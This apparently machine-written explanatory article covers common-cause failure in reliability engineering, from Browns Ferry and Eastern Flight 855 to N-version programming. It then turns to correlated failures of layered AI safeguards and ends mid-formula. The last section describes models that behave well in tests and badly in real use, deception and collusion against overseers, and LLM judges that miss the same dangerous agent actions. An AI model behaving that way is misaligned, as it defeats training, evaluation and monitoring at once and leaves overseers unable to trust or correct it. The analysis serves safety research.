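# Common-cause failure in safety engineering and correlated failures of AI safeguards

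## How one cause defeats several safeguards

A common-cause failure occurs when one cause makes two or more components or safeguards fail. The nuclear industry has led the study of these failures since the 1970s, and safety-system standards in nearly every industry now require designers to allow for them. They matter for anything that relies on a backup, such as reactor cooling pumps, aircraft engines, and, more recently, the layers of filters and monitors that developers put around AI systems.

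Engineers build in backups in two ways. Redundancy means having more than one component or safeguard that can do the same job, such as two pumps where one would be enough. Defence in depth means using several layers of protection, so that harm occurs only if all of them fail. Redundant parts are often identical, while the layers of a defence in depth may have little in common. A reactor, for example, has cladding around its fuel, a steel vessel around the core and a concrete building around the vessel. Both methods greatly reduce the chance of total failure when the individual failures are unrelated, because their probabilities multiply. If two safeguards each fail one time in a hundred, and the failures are unrelated, both fail together one time in ten thousand. A shared cause of failure makes it more likely that both fail together.

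Common-cause failure still has no generally accepted definition after almost five decades of analysis, as the Norwegian reliability engineers Rausand and Lundteigen point out in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Procedures for conducting common cause failure analysis in probabilistic safety assessment* (1992) defines it most plainly, as multiple failures of components from shared root causes. IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety systems, adds that the whole system must fail as a result. A 1980 definition by Smith and Watson, which Rausand and Lundteigen consider perhaps the most comprehensive, requires the failures to occur within a critical period, such as the time an aircraft spends in the air. The period matters because an aircraft whose two engines fail from the same flaw a month apart still has one working engine each time.

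Common-mode failure means several components failing in the same way. Many engineers and much of the early literature use the term interchangeably with common-cause failure, but strictly it is narrower. A fire that burns out one pump's motor and shorts another pump's control cable is a common cause, but the pumps fail in different modes. In a cascading failure, one component fails, its share of the load passes to its neighbours, and the extra load makes them fail too. Zio, in *Dependent Failures*, gives the 2003 blackout in the north-eastern United States as the standard example. The second component in a cascade would have survived if the first had, whereas in a common-cause failure it would have failed anyway, so spare capacity helps only against a cascade.

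Analysts split the shared cause into a root cause and a coupling factor, and engineers can address either one. The root cause is the basic fault, such as a wrong calibration value. The coupling factor is whatever exposes several components to that fault, such as the same design, software, room, maintenance crew or written procedure.

### The probability that two safeguards fail together

Write p1 and p2 for the probabilities that two safeguards fail on a given occasion. If the failures are independent, so that knowing about one is no help in predicting the other, the probability that both fail is

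p1·p2

In general it is

p1·p2 + phi·sqrt(p1(1−p1)·p2(1−p2))

Phi, the failure correlation, is the correlation between two yes-or-no failure records. It is 0 when the failures are not associated and 1 when the two safeguards fail on exactly the same cases. The formula is the definition of correlation rearranged. Phi equals the amount by which the probability of joint failure exceeds p1·p2, divided by the product of the two standard deviations. A yes-or-no event with probability p has a standard deviation of sqrt(p(1−p)).

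When failures are rare, even a small correlation between them greatly raises the probability that two safeguards fail together, and the proportional increase is larger for more reliable safeguards. If two safeguards each fail with probability 0.01 and phi is 0.1, a value that would look negligible in most statistical work, the joint probability is 0.0001 + 0.1 × 0.0099, or 0.00109, about eleven times the figure under independence. If each safeguard fails 30% of the time, the same phi raises the joint probability only from 0.09 to 0.111.

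Phi also has a maximum below 1 when two safeguards fail at different rates. If one fails 1% of the time and the other 10% of the time, phi cannot exceed about 0.30. It reaches that maximum when every case that defeats the stronger safeguard also defeats the weaker one. Both then fail together 1% of the time, as often as the stronger safeguard would fail if used alone. A modest phi can therefore mean that the weaker safeguard adds nothing to the stronger one.

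WASH-1400, the 1975 Reactor Safety Study of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), was one of the first large attempts to estimate the probability that safeguards fail together. If two failures with probabilities p1 and p2 are positively related, their joint probability is at least p1·p2 (independence) and at most the smaller of p1 and p2 (complete dependence). WASH-1400 used the geometric mean of these bounds as its estimate. For two channels that each fail with probability 0.01, the bounds are 0.0001 and 0.01, and the estimate is 0.001. Zio notes that the choice of the geometric mean has no proven theoretical foundation.

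### The beta-factor model

Analysts can identify some shared causes in advance. If every redundant component depends on one power supply, they include the power supply in the risk model as a separate item, which can greatly raise the estimated probability of failure. Zio gives an example in which each component is out of action with probability 0.2. With fifteen of them in parallel, the probability of total failure is below one in ten billion if they fail independently. If all fifteen depend on a power supply that fails with probability 0.00001, the probability of total failure is at least 0.00001, which is more than 100,000 times higher.

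Many other shared causes are hard to list, and for these analysts use a single allowance. The most common is the beta-factor model, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975. It splits a component's failure rate into an independent part and a part from causes that also disable all its redundant partners. The beta factor is the second part as a fraction of the whole. For two identical channels with failure probability p, the probability that both fail is approximately

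((1−beta)·p)² + beta·p

Suppose each channel's failure probability p is 0.01 and beta is 0.1. The independent part of p is then 0.009 and the shared part is 0.001. Two channels both fail with probability (0.009)² + 0.001, or 0.00108, compared with 0.0001 if they were independent. Adding a third channel changes only the first term, from (0.009)² to (0.009)³, and lowers the total to about 0.0010. Any number of further channels would reduce that total by less than 0.1%. Halving beta to 0.05 with only two channels would reduce the probability to 0.00059.

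| Channels, each failing with probability 0.01 | Independence | WASH-1400 geometric mean | Beta factor of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.00108 |
| 3 | 0.000001 | 0.0001 | 0.00100 |
| 4 | 0.00000001 | 0.00001 | 0.00100 |

The two 1975 methods nearly agree on a pair of channels and then part company. Under the WASH-1400 rule each extra channel still buys a tenfold improvement. Under the beta-factor model there is a floor at beta·p that no amount of duplication can lower. (For a pair of equally good channels with small p, beta and phi are almost the same number; in the example phi comes to 0.099.)

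People who worked on reactor protection systems already knew about this floor. Apostolakis (1975), in *The Effect of a Certain Class of Potential Common Mode Failures*, re-derived some earlier calculations by the engineer Epler, whose inputs are close to those in the table. Epler assumed that a protection channel fails by chance at a rate of 0.1 per year, that something disables all the channels together at a rate of 0.01 per year, and that staff test the channels every tenth of a year. Between tests, the probability that every channel fails by chance is 0.0001 with two channels and 0.00000001 with four, while the common event has probability 0.001 in both cases. With four channels, a calculation that counts only chance failures therefore leaves out a cause that is 100,000 times more likely. Apostolakis also calculated that, at these rates, the common cause outweighs chance once a system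 has more than 1.5 channels, which means as soon as it has one backup.

Safety equipment often fails without any visible sign, and staff discover the fault only at the next test. For a pair of channels with failure rate λ and test interval τ, Rausand and Lundteigen give the average probability of failure on demand as [(1−beta)λτ]²/3 + beta·λτ/2. Requiring two working channels out of three, instead of one out of two, triples the first term but doesn't change the second, the common-cause term, because the model assumes that a shared cause disables every channel. That assumption is crude for larger groups, where a bad batch of parts might disable two pumps out of four. The alpha-factor model, which Mosleh and Siu proposed in 1987, drops this assumption. O'Connor and Mosleh explain in *Extending the Alpha Factor Model for Cause Based Treatment* that the model assigns a separate fraction of failure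 events to those that disable one component, two components, three and so on.

According to the IAEA, European and Scandinavian benchmark exercises in the 1980s found that the choice between such models made little difference so long as analysts used a consistent set of data. Good data are scarce because multiple failures are rare and no two plants are quite alike. Apostolakis also warned that a system can always suffer a multiple failure that nobody has seen before. The industry has pooled its records in an international database since 1994, but analysts who apply a ratio from that database to a particular plant are still assuming that it holds there.

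The beta of 0.1 in the example is a conventional figure, which the IAEA offers as a presumably conservative value for screening, a first pass in which analysts decide which groups of components deserve detailed study. Designers outside the nuclear industry often get beta from a checklist. The one in IEC 61508 has 37 questions on matters such as separation, training and environmental control. It gives values between 1% and 10% for sensors and valves, and between 0.5% and 5% for the logic that connects them. An older checklist by Humphreys runs from 0.1% for the best practice on every item to 30% for the worst. Experts chose these scores by judgement, and Rausand and Lundteigen complain that the IEC scores look somewhat arbitrary and come without explanation. Govardhan Rao (2026), in *Towards an Improved β-factor Estimation for Safety-Critical Railway Systems*, found 20 distinct versions of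 the beta-factor model in the literature and argues that the IEC method often overestimates beta. The reasoning behind the floor in the table is therefore sound, but the floor's height in any given plant is uncertain by perhaps a factor of ten.

### Browns Ferry, 1975

On 22 March 1975, a worker at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama was checking for air leaks with a lit candle. The flame ignited a temporary polyurethane seal where cables passed through a wall. According to the NRC, the fire spread quickly into the seal and the cables, causing significant damage in the cable spreading room and the Unit 1 reactor building. The spreading room was directly below the control room shared by Units 1 and 2. Lochbaum (2016), in *Nuclear Plant Accidents*, stresses that the fire reached the power and control cables of safety systems and their backups. It damaged more than 1,600 cables. Taylor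 and McGrattan (2025), in *Response Bias of Electrical Cable Coatings at Fire Conditions*, report that Unit 1 lost all of its emergency core cooling equipment and Unit 2 lost much of its own.

The pumps themselves were mostly sound, but their cables shared a route. This physical proximity was the coupling factor that allowed one small fire to disable many separate systems.

The NRC's *Cable Tray Fire Causes Extensive Damage at Browns Ferry* describes how one fire disabled several means of cooling a reactor. The fire began at about 12:20. About twenty minutes later the operators saw the controls and instruments of the emergency cooling systems behaving oddly, and at 12:51 they shut down the Unit 1 reactor. Three minutes later, electrical boards that powered the cooling systems went dead. At about 1:00 the main steam valves closed, which cut off the steam that drove the remaining high-pressure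 feedwater pumps. A reactor still produces heat after shutdown and needs a steady supply of water, so at 1:20 the operators opened relief valves remotely to lower the pressure enough for the condensate booster pumps, which were not emergency equipment, to push water in. At 6:00 p.m. the relief valves lost their supply of control air and closed. Pressure rose again, and pumps that the fire had not damaged could no longer deliver water. Until the crew regained control of the valves at 9:50, only the small pumps that serve the control rods were supplying the reactor with water.

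The water never fell below 1.22 metres above the fuel, compared with a normal level of 5.08 metres. The NRC record also lists other sources of water that the operators could have brought in, including pumps from Unit 2 and a cooling system that needed only a short piece of pipe stored nearby. The fire defeated nearly all the safeguards designed to cool the fuel, but the operators kept it covered with water by improvising with ordinary equipment.

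Engineers already knew of the danger. The NRC's *The Browns Ferry Nuclear Plant Fire of 1975 Knowledge Management Digest* lists an industry standard on the independence of safety circuits and a regulatory guide on the physical independence of electrical systems, both from 1974. But the plant received its construction permit in 1966 and was reviewed for its operating licence in 1970–72. In *Recommendations Related to Browns Ferry Fire*, the NRC's own review group (Collins, Levine and colleagues, 1976) conceded that much of what seemed evident after the fire had not been evident before it.

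### Eastern Air Lines Flight 855, 1983

Physically separating components does not protect them from a mistake that people repeat on each one. On 5 May 1983, an Eastern Air Lines Lockheed L-1011 left Miami for Nassau with 172 people aboard. All three of its engines, one on each wing and one in the tail, were leaking oil.

The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Eastern L-1011 Flight 855 Accident Report* (1984) traces the leak to the night before. Each engine had a chip detector, a magnetic plug in the oil line that collects metal particles to give early warning of wear. Mechanics replaced the plugs regularly, and each plug needed two rubber O-ring seals. They usually collected plugs with the seals already fitted from a cabinet in the foreman's office. That night the cabinet was empty, so one mechanic drew three plugs from the stock room, for the first time in his career. These had no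 O-rings, though they came in sealed plastic with a tag marking them as serviceable.

One mechanic worked on the wing engines and another on the tail engine. Neither looked for seals, although the work card called for new ones. The mechanic on the wing engines worked by feel through a small access door, by the headlights of a tug. The two men then turned each engine over with its starter for about ten seconds and saw no oil. Eastern's later tests found that a leak took about twenty seconds to show. Two apparent safeguards, a second mechanic and a leak check, therefore also failed, because both men got their parts from the same source and made the same assumption about it, and the work card gave no minimum time for the check.

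At about 9:15 in the morning, the low-pressure light for the tail engine came on, so the crew shut the engine down and turned back to Miami. Soon the oil gauges for all three engines read zero. The crew reported that they thought the indications were faulty. The captain later put the chance of all three engines running out of oil at once at "one in millions I would think", an estimate that assumes the engines would lose oil independently. The crew did consider a common cause, but in the instruments, and the maintenance centre confirmed by radio that one electrical supply fed all three oil-quantity gauges. The NTSB judged this reasoning logical given the time they had. One wing engine stopped at 9:28 and the other at 9:33. The aircraft glided from about 13,000 feet to about 4,000 before the crew restarted the tail engine, and it landed on that engine at 9:46 with nobody hurt. The restarted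 engine held less oil than the two that had failed, and it still ran only because the crew had shut it down early.

In the previous twenty months, Eastern had recorded twelve incidents of oil loss involving the same part. Eight led to an engine shutdown, and plugs without seals caused three of those, according to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation(s) A-84-8 and -9* (1984). Eastern revised the work card after the early cases, but otherwise it and the Federal Aviation Administration blamed each incident on the individual mechanic and responded with discipline or retraining. Each incident before Flight 855 had disabled at most one engine and the redundancy had worked, which may be part of why nobody examined them together.

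### Engineering defences

A defence can reduce root causes or remove coupling factors, the links that let one cause defeat several safeguards. Better components, tighter temperature control and more careful work reduce root causes, so they lower both independent and shared failures. Only removing coupling factors specifically lowers beta, the fraction of failures that are shared, and each method of removing them addresses a particular link.

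Physical separation helps when a single cause, such as a fire, would otherwise reach redundant equipment in the same place. After Browns Ferry, US regulators required plants to separate the redundant circuits needed for safe shutdown. NIRS's *Safety Deficiencies at Browns Ferry Nuclear*, a campaign group's critique of the plant, lists three permitted methods. A plant can separate the circuits with a three-hour fire barrier, a one-hour barrier plus smoke detectors and automatic suppression, or 20 feet of space free of combustible material, also with detectors and suppression. Any of these would have made a large difference in the 1975 fire, but they would not have helped Flight 855, whose engines were already about as far apart as an airliner allows.

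Safeguards that use different technologies do not share a design. For example, a plant can pair a pump driven by an electric motor with one driven by a steam turbine, or back up a pressure sensor with a temperature sensor. Nuclear analysts usually treat fully diverse components as immune to common-cause failure, though the IAEA urges care where diverse machines contain identical parts. Its guide also describes the Surry plant in Virginia, where diversity gave less protection than it seemed to. The auxiliary feedwater system had two motor-driven pumps and one turbine-driven pump, but all three pumped the same fluid, and analysts found that steam binding, in which vapour in a pump prevents it from moving water, could stop them all. Some industries avoid diversity because mixed equipment is more complex and gives maintenance staff more ways to make mistakes. Experiments have tested whether diversity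 works for software, where separate teams write programs for the same task.

In staggered maintenance, staff service redundant components on different days, preferably with different people and different batches of parts, so that an error affects only one component and can be discovered before anyone repeats it. Splitting the job between two people was not enough at Eastern, because they still did it in one night with one set of parts. If the mechanics had changed one plug per night, the first flight would probably have lost one engine and landed on the other two. Frequent inspection shortens the time that a hidden fault can persist, which lowers both terms of the beta-factor formula, but each inspection is also an opportunity to introduce the same fault in every component. In September 1981, Eastern had shortened the interval between chip detector removals from about 90 flight-hours to about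 22.

Maintenance may deserve more attention than it gets. Govardhan Rao compared the defences in IEC 61508 with historical railway safety data and found that operational factors were the main contributors to common-cause failure, whereas the standard emphasises design.

Aircraft designers look for coupling factors with three analyses, which the industry guidelines ARP4754A and ARP4761 group as common-cause analysis. Zonal analysis deals with proximity. Engineers go through the aircraft compartment by compartment, checking what is installed together and what a leak, a chafed wire or a hot duct would do to its neighbours. This analysis is meant to catch arrangements like the cable spreading room at Browns Ferry. Particular-risk analysis deals with exposure to a single violent event, such as a bird strike, a burst tyre, a fire or fragments from a broken engine. For each event, engineers trace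 everything in its path, which may cross several compartments that each looked safe alone.

Common-mode analysis covers links that no drawing of the aircraft shows, namely shared design, manufacture, software and maintenance. Engineers return to the reliability calculation, find each place where someone multiplied two failure probabilities, and check whether the two failures really are independent. If one crew services all three of an aircraft's engines in one night, whether the engines could fail independently depends on the crew's work card and the parts in the stock room as much as on the engines themselves.

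## Why independently written programs fail on the same inputs

An identical backup copy of a program gives no protection against a mistake in the program, because an input that makes one copy fail makes them all fail. Engineers try to avoid this with design diversity, which means building the backups differently. The best-known form for software is N-version programming, which Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis proposed in the 1970s. Several teams write the same program from one specification without talking to each other. The versions run side by side, and a voter passes on the majority's answer, so if one of three versions is wrong, the two correct ones outvote it.

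*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) lists systems that already used separately written programs. The Airbus A310 compared two programs to control its slats and flaps, and Swedish State Railways turned its signals red if two programs disagreed. One enthusiast suggested buying versions by mail order from hobbyists, arguing that voting would make up for their low quality. All of this relied on the assumption that programs written independently also fail independently. If that is true and three versions each fail on one input in a thousand, a majority fails on only about three inputs in a million.

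### The Knight and Leveson experiment

To test the assumption, Knight and Leveson gave one specification to students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, who wrote 27 Pascal programs from it. The task, which came from an aerospace company, was to read simulated radar echoes, check fifteen geometric conditions and decide whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other. Before entering the experiment, each program had to pass its own set of 200 random test cases, so that the acceptance test would not filter the same faults out of all of them.

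The programs then ran on the same million random inputs. A program failed on an input if it crashed or if any of its 241 results differed from those of a reference program. Six programs never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of inputs. Yet two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. Knight and Leveson do not print the number expected if failures were independent, but their formula and failure counts give about 127. They calculated that the observed count was 100.51 standard deviations above the expected count, and anything above 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% level. More than half of the 1,255 inputs caused at least three programs to fail, and two inputs caused eight to fail.

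Programs written on opposite sides of the country still failed on the same inputs. In a million tests, one Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and one Irvine program failed on the same 323 and 613 others. If their failures had been independent, the expected number of shared failures would have been 0.3. The correlation coefficient (phi) between their failures is about 0.59, the maximum possible given their two failure rates.

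About half of the faults that Knight and Leveson found involved two or more programs. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at the limited precision the task required. More than one programmer forgot one of the two angles (0 and 180 degrees) to check for when testing whether three points lay on a straight line. Knight and Leveson did not attribute any of the shared faults to the specification. Experience did not prevent them either. The most experienced real-time programmer in the group, who had worked at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, shared several faults with the others.

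Avizienis and three of his former students, John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph, objected strongly, arguing that the experiment tested a casual classroom process, that 200 acceptance tests were far too few, and that a six-page specification left little room for diversity. Their own study of flight-control software, with a 64-page specification and six teams, had found only one pair of identical faults among the 82 removed before acceptance.

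In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson (1990) answered that their programs failed less often than those in any of the UCLA studies that had published failure rates. The UCLA specification was long because it prescribed algorithms, which reduces diversity. Nobody had tested the flight-control programs for independence, and counting identical faults could not show whether they failed independently, because different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. A NASA group that included Kelly had since tested another set of programs and also rejected independence. Knight and Leveson accepted that using students was a weakness, but the UCLA experiments had also used students.

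The reply is convincing on independence, but the critics were right that the way teams work affects how many mistakes they share. Bishop's *Review of Software Design Diversity* (1995) counts eight similar faults in the 1986 programs, one of which was present in four versions. A later flight-control experiment with tighter management and much heavier testing had only two similar faults, neither of them in more than two versions. Dependent failures still limited the benefit of voting in the later experiments.

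### Difficulty alone produces coincident failures

*A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) had already shown that programs will fail together even if their programmers have no influence on each other, so such results can occur without shared textbooks or habits of thought.

Consider all the programs that teams might write for a given specification, some more likely than others. Let theta(x) be the probability that a program drawn at random from this population fails on input x. This is the difficulty of x. Now draw two programs independently, which is the ideal that separate teams try to reach. On any particular input x, both fail with probability

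theta(x)²

In use, the input varies too. One program fails on a random input with probability equal to the mean of theta, and both fail with probability equal to the mean of theta². By the definition of variance,

mean of theta² = (mean of theta)² + variance of theta

The first term on the right is the joint probability under independence, p1·p2 in the earlier notation. The second term is zero if every input is equally difficult and positive otherwise. Even though the two programs fail independently on any given input, their failures on a randomly chosen input are therefore positively correlated when difficulty varies. A failure of the first program is evidence that the input is hard, so the second program is more likely to fail too.

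Suppose theta is 0.1 on a tenth of inputs and 0 on the rest. Its mean is 0.01, so if two programs failed independently, both would fail on 0.0001 of inputs. The actual rate is a tenth of 0.1², or 0.001, which is ten times higher. The difference of 0.0009 is the variance of theta. In the table, the failure rate of a single program stays at 0.01 while the difficulty is concentrated on fewer and fewer inputs.

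| Share of inputs that are hard | Theta on hard inputs | One program fails | Two programs both fail | Majority of three fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.0003 |
| 1 in 10 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.0028 |
| 1 in 50 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.01 |
| 1 in 100 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The failure rate of a single program therefore does not show how much a second or third will help. Majority voting gives no benefit on inputs where half the population of programs fails, and it makes failure more likely where more than half fail. On an input with theta of 0.6, a single program fails 60% of the time but a majority vote of three fails 65% of the time, and adding more versions pushes the failure rate towards 100%.

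Eckhardt and Lee also considered a milder case, in which no input causes more than a tenth of programs to fail and the average failure rate is 0.0002. Bringing the combined failure rate below one in a billion would take five versions if they failed independently, but takes seventeen under their model.

An input can be difficult in this sense even if a programmer would find nothing hard about it. Bishop describes one way this happens, called error masking. Suppose a program should output "yes" if any one of several conditions holds. A mistake in one condition has no effect when another condition is met, because the answer is "yes" either way. The mistake can cause a failure only on inputs where all the other conditions are false, and those inputs are the same for every version. If the correct answer is "no" on one input in a hundred, coincident failures will be roughly a hundred times as common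 as independence predicts, even when the mistakes are unrelated. The missile-launch task has many such conditions, so Bishop suspects that the 1986 experiment was something of a worst case.

The model cannot predict the reliability of a new system. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) point out in *Modelling software design diversity* that estimating theta for even one input would take a large number of independently written programs. The results are also averages over all the pairs of programs that teams might write, so a particular pair may do much better or much worse.

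### Methods that find different inputs hard

The Eckhardt–Lee result assumes that both programs come from the same population. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, dropped that assumption. If one team must use method A and the other method B, say with different languages and different testing regimes, each method has its own difficulty function. The probability that both programs fail becomes

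(mean of theta_A)·(mean of theta_B) + covariance of theta_A and theta_B

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. If methods A and B each produce the pattern in the example above, with theta of 0.1 on a tenth of inputs, the joint failure rate depends on how many of their hard inputs overlap. If the same tenth is hard for both, the rate is 0.001, as before. If half of A's hard inputs are also hard for B, it is 0.0005. At an overlap of one tenth it is 0.0001, which matches independence. With no overlap, the covariance is negative and the programs never fail together.

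Two programs can therefore fail together less often than independence would predict, and Bishop reports a case from experiments on reactor-protection software. Some pairs of faults almost never coincided because one program's fault could only produce a wrong 1 and the other's only a wrong 0, so one of the two was always right. But nobody can count on this in advance. Littlewood and Miller found a positive correlation between difficulty functions in the 1986 data. They found a negative correlation in another experiment, but the researchers had planted the errors, and Littlewood and colleagues call that case rather contrived.

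When only one of two programs has to work, writing them by two equally good methods should be at least as safe on average as using one method for both, and safer if the methods tend to fail on different inputs. If one method is much less reliable, two programs written by the better method may be safer, even if the methods fail on quite different inputs.

### AI coding agents repeat the experiment

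The 1986 experiment needed 27 people to write 27 programs, but AI coding agents, which write and test software themselves, can now produce dozens cheaply. Using agents from different companies seems like a simple way to get different methods. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the 1986 specification to five agent tools running 23 models from several companies and asked for programs in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200-case acceptance test and were then run on a million random inputs.

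Of the 48 programs, 27 never failed. (Six of the 27 programs in 1986 never failed; Ron and colleagues state that 24 of those earlier programs failed, but the original table shows 21.) If the new programs had failed independently, 115 coincident failures would be expected. There were 429, which is 29 standard deviations more. Changing the language or the tool often made no difference. In 146 pairs of programs written in different languages, both programs failed at least once, and 81 of those pairs failed on exactly the same inputs.

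The main cause was one geometric mistake. Two of the fifteen conditions ask whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but a smaller circle will contain them when they form a long, flat triangle. The mistake appeared in all three languages and in programs from several vendors, although none of the programs from OpenAI's Codex tool had any failures.

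Ron and colleagues then formed every possible trio from the 48 programs and let each trio vote. The average number of failures per million inputs fell from 387 for single programs to 131 for trios, and 68% of trios never failed. They call this the strongest evidence yet that N-version programming with coding agents is useful. But one program failed 10,469 times and accounts for more than half of the 387. Without it, the average for a single program is 173, so most of the improvement came from outvoting that program.

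The published counts fit a pattern in which 18 of the 48 programs fail on the same 419 inputs. Voting doesn't help a trio that contains at least two of the 18, which fails on all 419 inputs, but most other trios never fail. Voting among more programs from the same pool would help only because the 18 are a minority.

The study covers a single specification, which has been public for decades and may have been in the models' training data. Each combination of tool, model and language also produced only one program, so repeating the study would give somewhat different counts.

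### Why voting can help even when failures are correlated

Programs with correlated failures do not always fail together, and a voted trio gives the right answer whenever at least two of its members do. *N-version design Versus one Good Version* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2000) reports that in the 1986 data, single programs failed on average 698 times per million inputs and voted trios 37 times, a nineteenfold improvement. The published failure counts imply that if the programs had failed independently, trios would have failed about once per million inputs, an improvement of more than 600 times. Voting was still well worth using, but assuming independence would have overstated its benefit more than thirtyfold.

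These are averages over all trios. Some trios in the 1986 data were considerably less reliable than some single programs, and a designer who has only three versions cannot tell which kind of trio they make. The gain from voting also varies between projects and is hard to predict. Les Hatton, a software engineer, argued that it grows as the individual versions improve. Littlewood and colleagues found this broadly true as they removed the worst programs from the 1986 set. In NASA's later experiment, the pattern was closer to the reverse. Voting reduced failures only twofold under the conditions where single programs were most reliable, but 64-fold under conditions where they failed far more often.

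Testing the complete system would settle the question for moderate reliability targets, but not for the strictest ones. Aviation rules are usually read as allowing a critical system one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Butler and Finelli (1991), in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, imagine three versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If the versions were independent, a majority would fail together about three times in ten billion hours. If coincident failures instead occurred once in ten million hours, more than 300 times as often, engineers could test the system for 100 years and would probably never see one. No feasible experiment can therefore show that versions are independent at this level of reliability, although an experiment can show that they are not, as Knight and Leveson's did.

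## Whether layered AI safeguards fail independently

AI safeguards fail far more often than aircraft software, so a test of a few hundred cases can show whether they fail together. Developers usually combine several safeguards. They train a model to refuse harmful requests, filter its inputs and outputs, and use fixed rules or an LLM judge (a large language model that decides whether a text or action is acceptable) to check the actions it proposes. How much protection each layer adds depends on what it shares with the others.

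### What the layers can share

Two AI judges may run on the same base model, or on different models that learned from much the same text. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) lists six things that two AI roles can share: training data, base model, training methods and vendor, tools and prompts, the type of check, and the standard the check applies. Buying the second model from another vendor removes only some of this overlap, because vendors train on many of the same public data. A fixed rule is a different type of check, but it still fails if its author misunderstood what the system was supposed to prevent.

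Layers with nothing in common can also fail together on inputs that are hard for all of them, as Eckhardt and Lee showed for programs. A destructive command that looks like routine maintenance may get past a rule, a judge and a human reviewer. An adversary makes such inputs more frequent by searching for ones that get past every layer.

A model that recognises when people are testing it could undermine several safeguards at once. If it behaves well in tests and badly in real use, training rewards good behaviour that the model will later drop, the evaluation before release finds nothing wrong, and engineers tune monitors on behaviour unlike what the model will do once released. All three safeguards rely on tests, which are the coupling factor. A rule that blocks database deletion does not rely on them, because it matches the same command in tests and in real use.

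### Seven techniques and seven ways to fail

In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2026) examined seven techniques for keeping AI systems from causing harm and asked which conditions would make each one fail. Three train a model on feedback. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's outputs, and training makes the kind they rate highly more likely. In the AI-feedback variant (RLAIF), another model rates the outputs, guided by written principles. In weak-to-strong generalization, a weaker supervisor trains a more capable model.

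The other four differ more from one another. In debate, two AI systems argue before a human judge. Representation engineering finds and alters patterns of activity inside a model that are associated with concepts such as honesty. Scientist AI is a proposed system that would explain and predict without pursuing goals of its own. In iterated amplification, a person splits a hard task among weaker AIs and trains a stronger one on the result.

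The failure modes are conditions that might defeat techniques of very different kinds:

- **Cost:** the technique is so expensive, in money or performance, that developers skip it.
- **Capability:** AI becomes extremely capable, or improves in sudden jumps.
- **Deception:** models learn early in training to pretend that they share human goals. This is the mode closest to test recognition, though a model could also behave differently in tests without any such plan.
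- **Collusion:** AI systems work together against the people overseeing them.
- **Emergent misalignment:** training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave broadly.
- **Evaluation:** checking an answer is not much easier than producing it.
- **Generalisation:** a model draws dangerous lessons from its safety training.

In the table, "yes" means the failure mode applies to the technique. An asterisk marks an entry that Dung and Mai contradict elsewhere in the paper.

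| Technique | Cost | Capability | Deception | Collusion | Emergent misalignment | Evaluation | Generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | no | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| RLAIF | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Weak-to-strong | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Debate | unclear | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Representation engineering | no | no | yes | no | no | no | yes* |
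| Scientist AI | yes | unclear* | no | unclear | no | no | no |
| Iterated amplification | yes | no | no* | no* | no | no | yes |

RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalization share five failure modes. Dung and Mai trace this to the training process all three use, in which a model first learns from a large body of text and developers then adjust it with examples and feedback. If checking answers turned out to be as hard as producing them, a developer who had combined these techniques could see all three fail. Debate and representation engineering complement each other much better because, apart from cost, the only failure mode they share in the table is dangerous generalisation.

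These entries are Dung and Mai's judgement. They ran no experiment and describe the analysis as highly exploratory. The contradictions also affect their recommendation of Scientist AI and iterated amplification as the techniques with the fewest failure modes. The table gives iterated amplification two failure modes, but they write in the text that its component AIs may deceive or collude, which brings the total to four. The table gives representation engineering two. In the text, they also count extreme capability as a failure mode of Scientist AI, where the table has "unclear". The asterisk on representation engineering refers to a sentence in the discussion that treats deception as its only weakness.

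Even a consistent table could not show how likely safeguards are to fail together, because one shared condition may be more likely than the other six combined, and two techniques vulnerable to the same condition may still fail on different occasions. Estimating that likelihood requires a record of individual cases.

### Rules and judges on 1,119 agent actions

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, collected verdicts from five safeguards on the same 1,119 proposed actions by AI agents, which act through software tools and can delete a database or publish a password with one command. Of these actions, 560 were labeled dangerous enough to block. One safeguard was a set of 174 rules that look for patterns in the text of the action. The other four were LLM judges, one recorded as OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and three from Anthropic's Claude family.

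Two of the Claude judges, Haiku and Opus, each missed 10.5% of the 560 dangerous actions. If they had failed independently, both would have missed about 1.1% of the actions, but both missed 5.2%, or 29 actions. The rule layer missed 13.4%, and both it and Opus missed 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if they failed independently. The correlation between failures, phi, was about 0.43 for the two judges and about −0.02 for the rules and Opus. In the beta-factor model used in nuclear engineering, the judges' joint miss rate corresponds to a beta of about 0.46, compared with the conventional 0.1.

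Yang converts these results into "multiplication-equivalent layers", the number of independent layers that would let through the same share of dangerous actions. The formula is

ln(joint miss rate) / ln(g)

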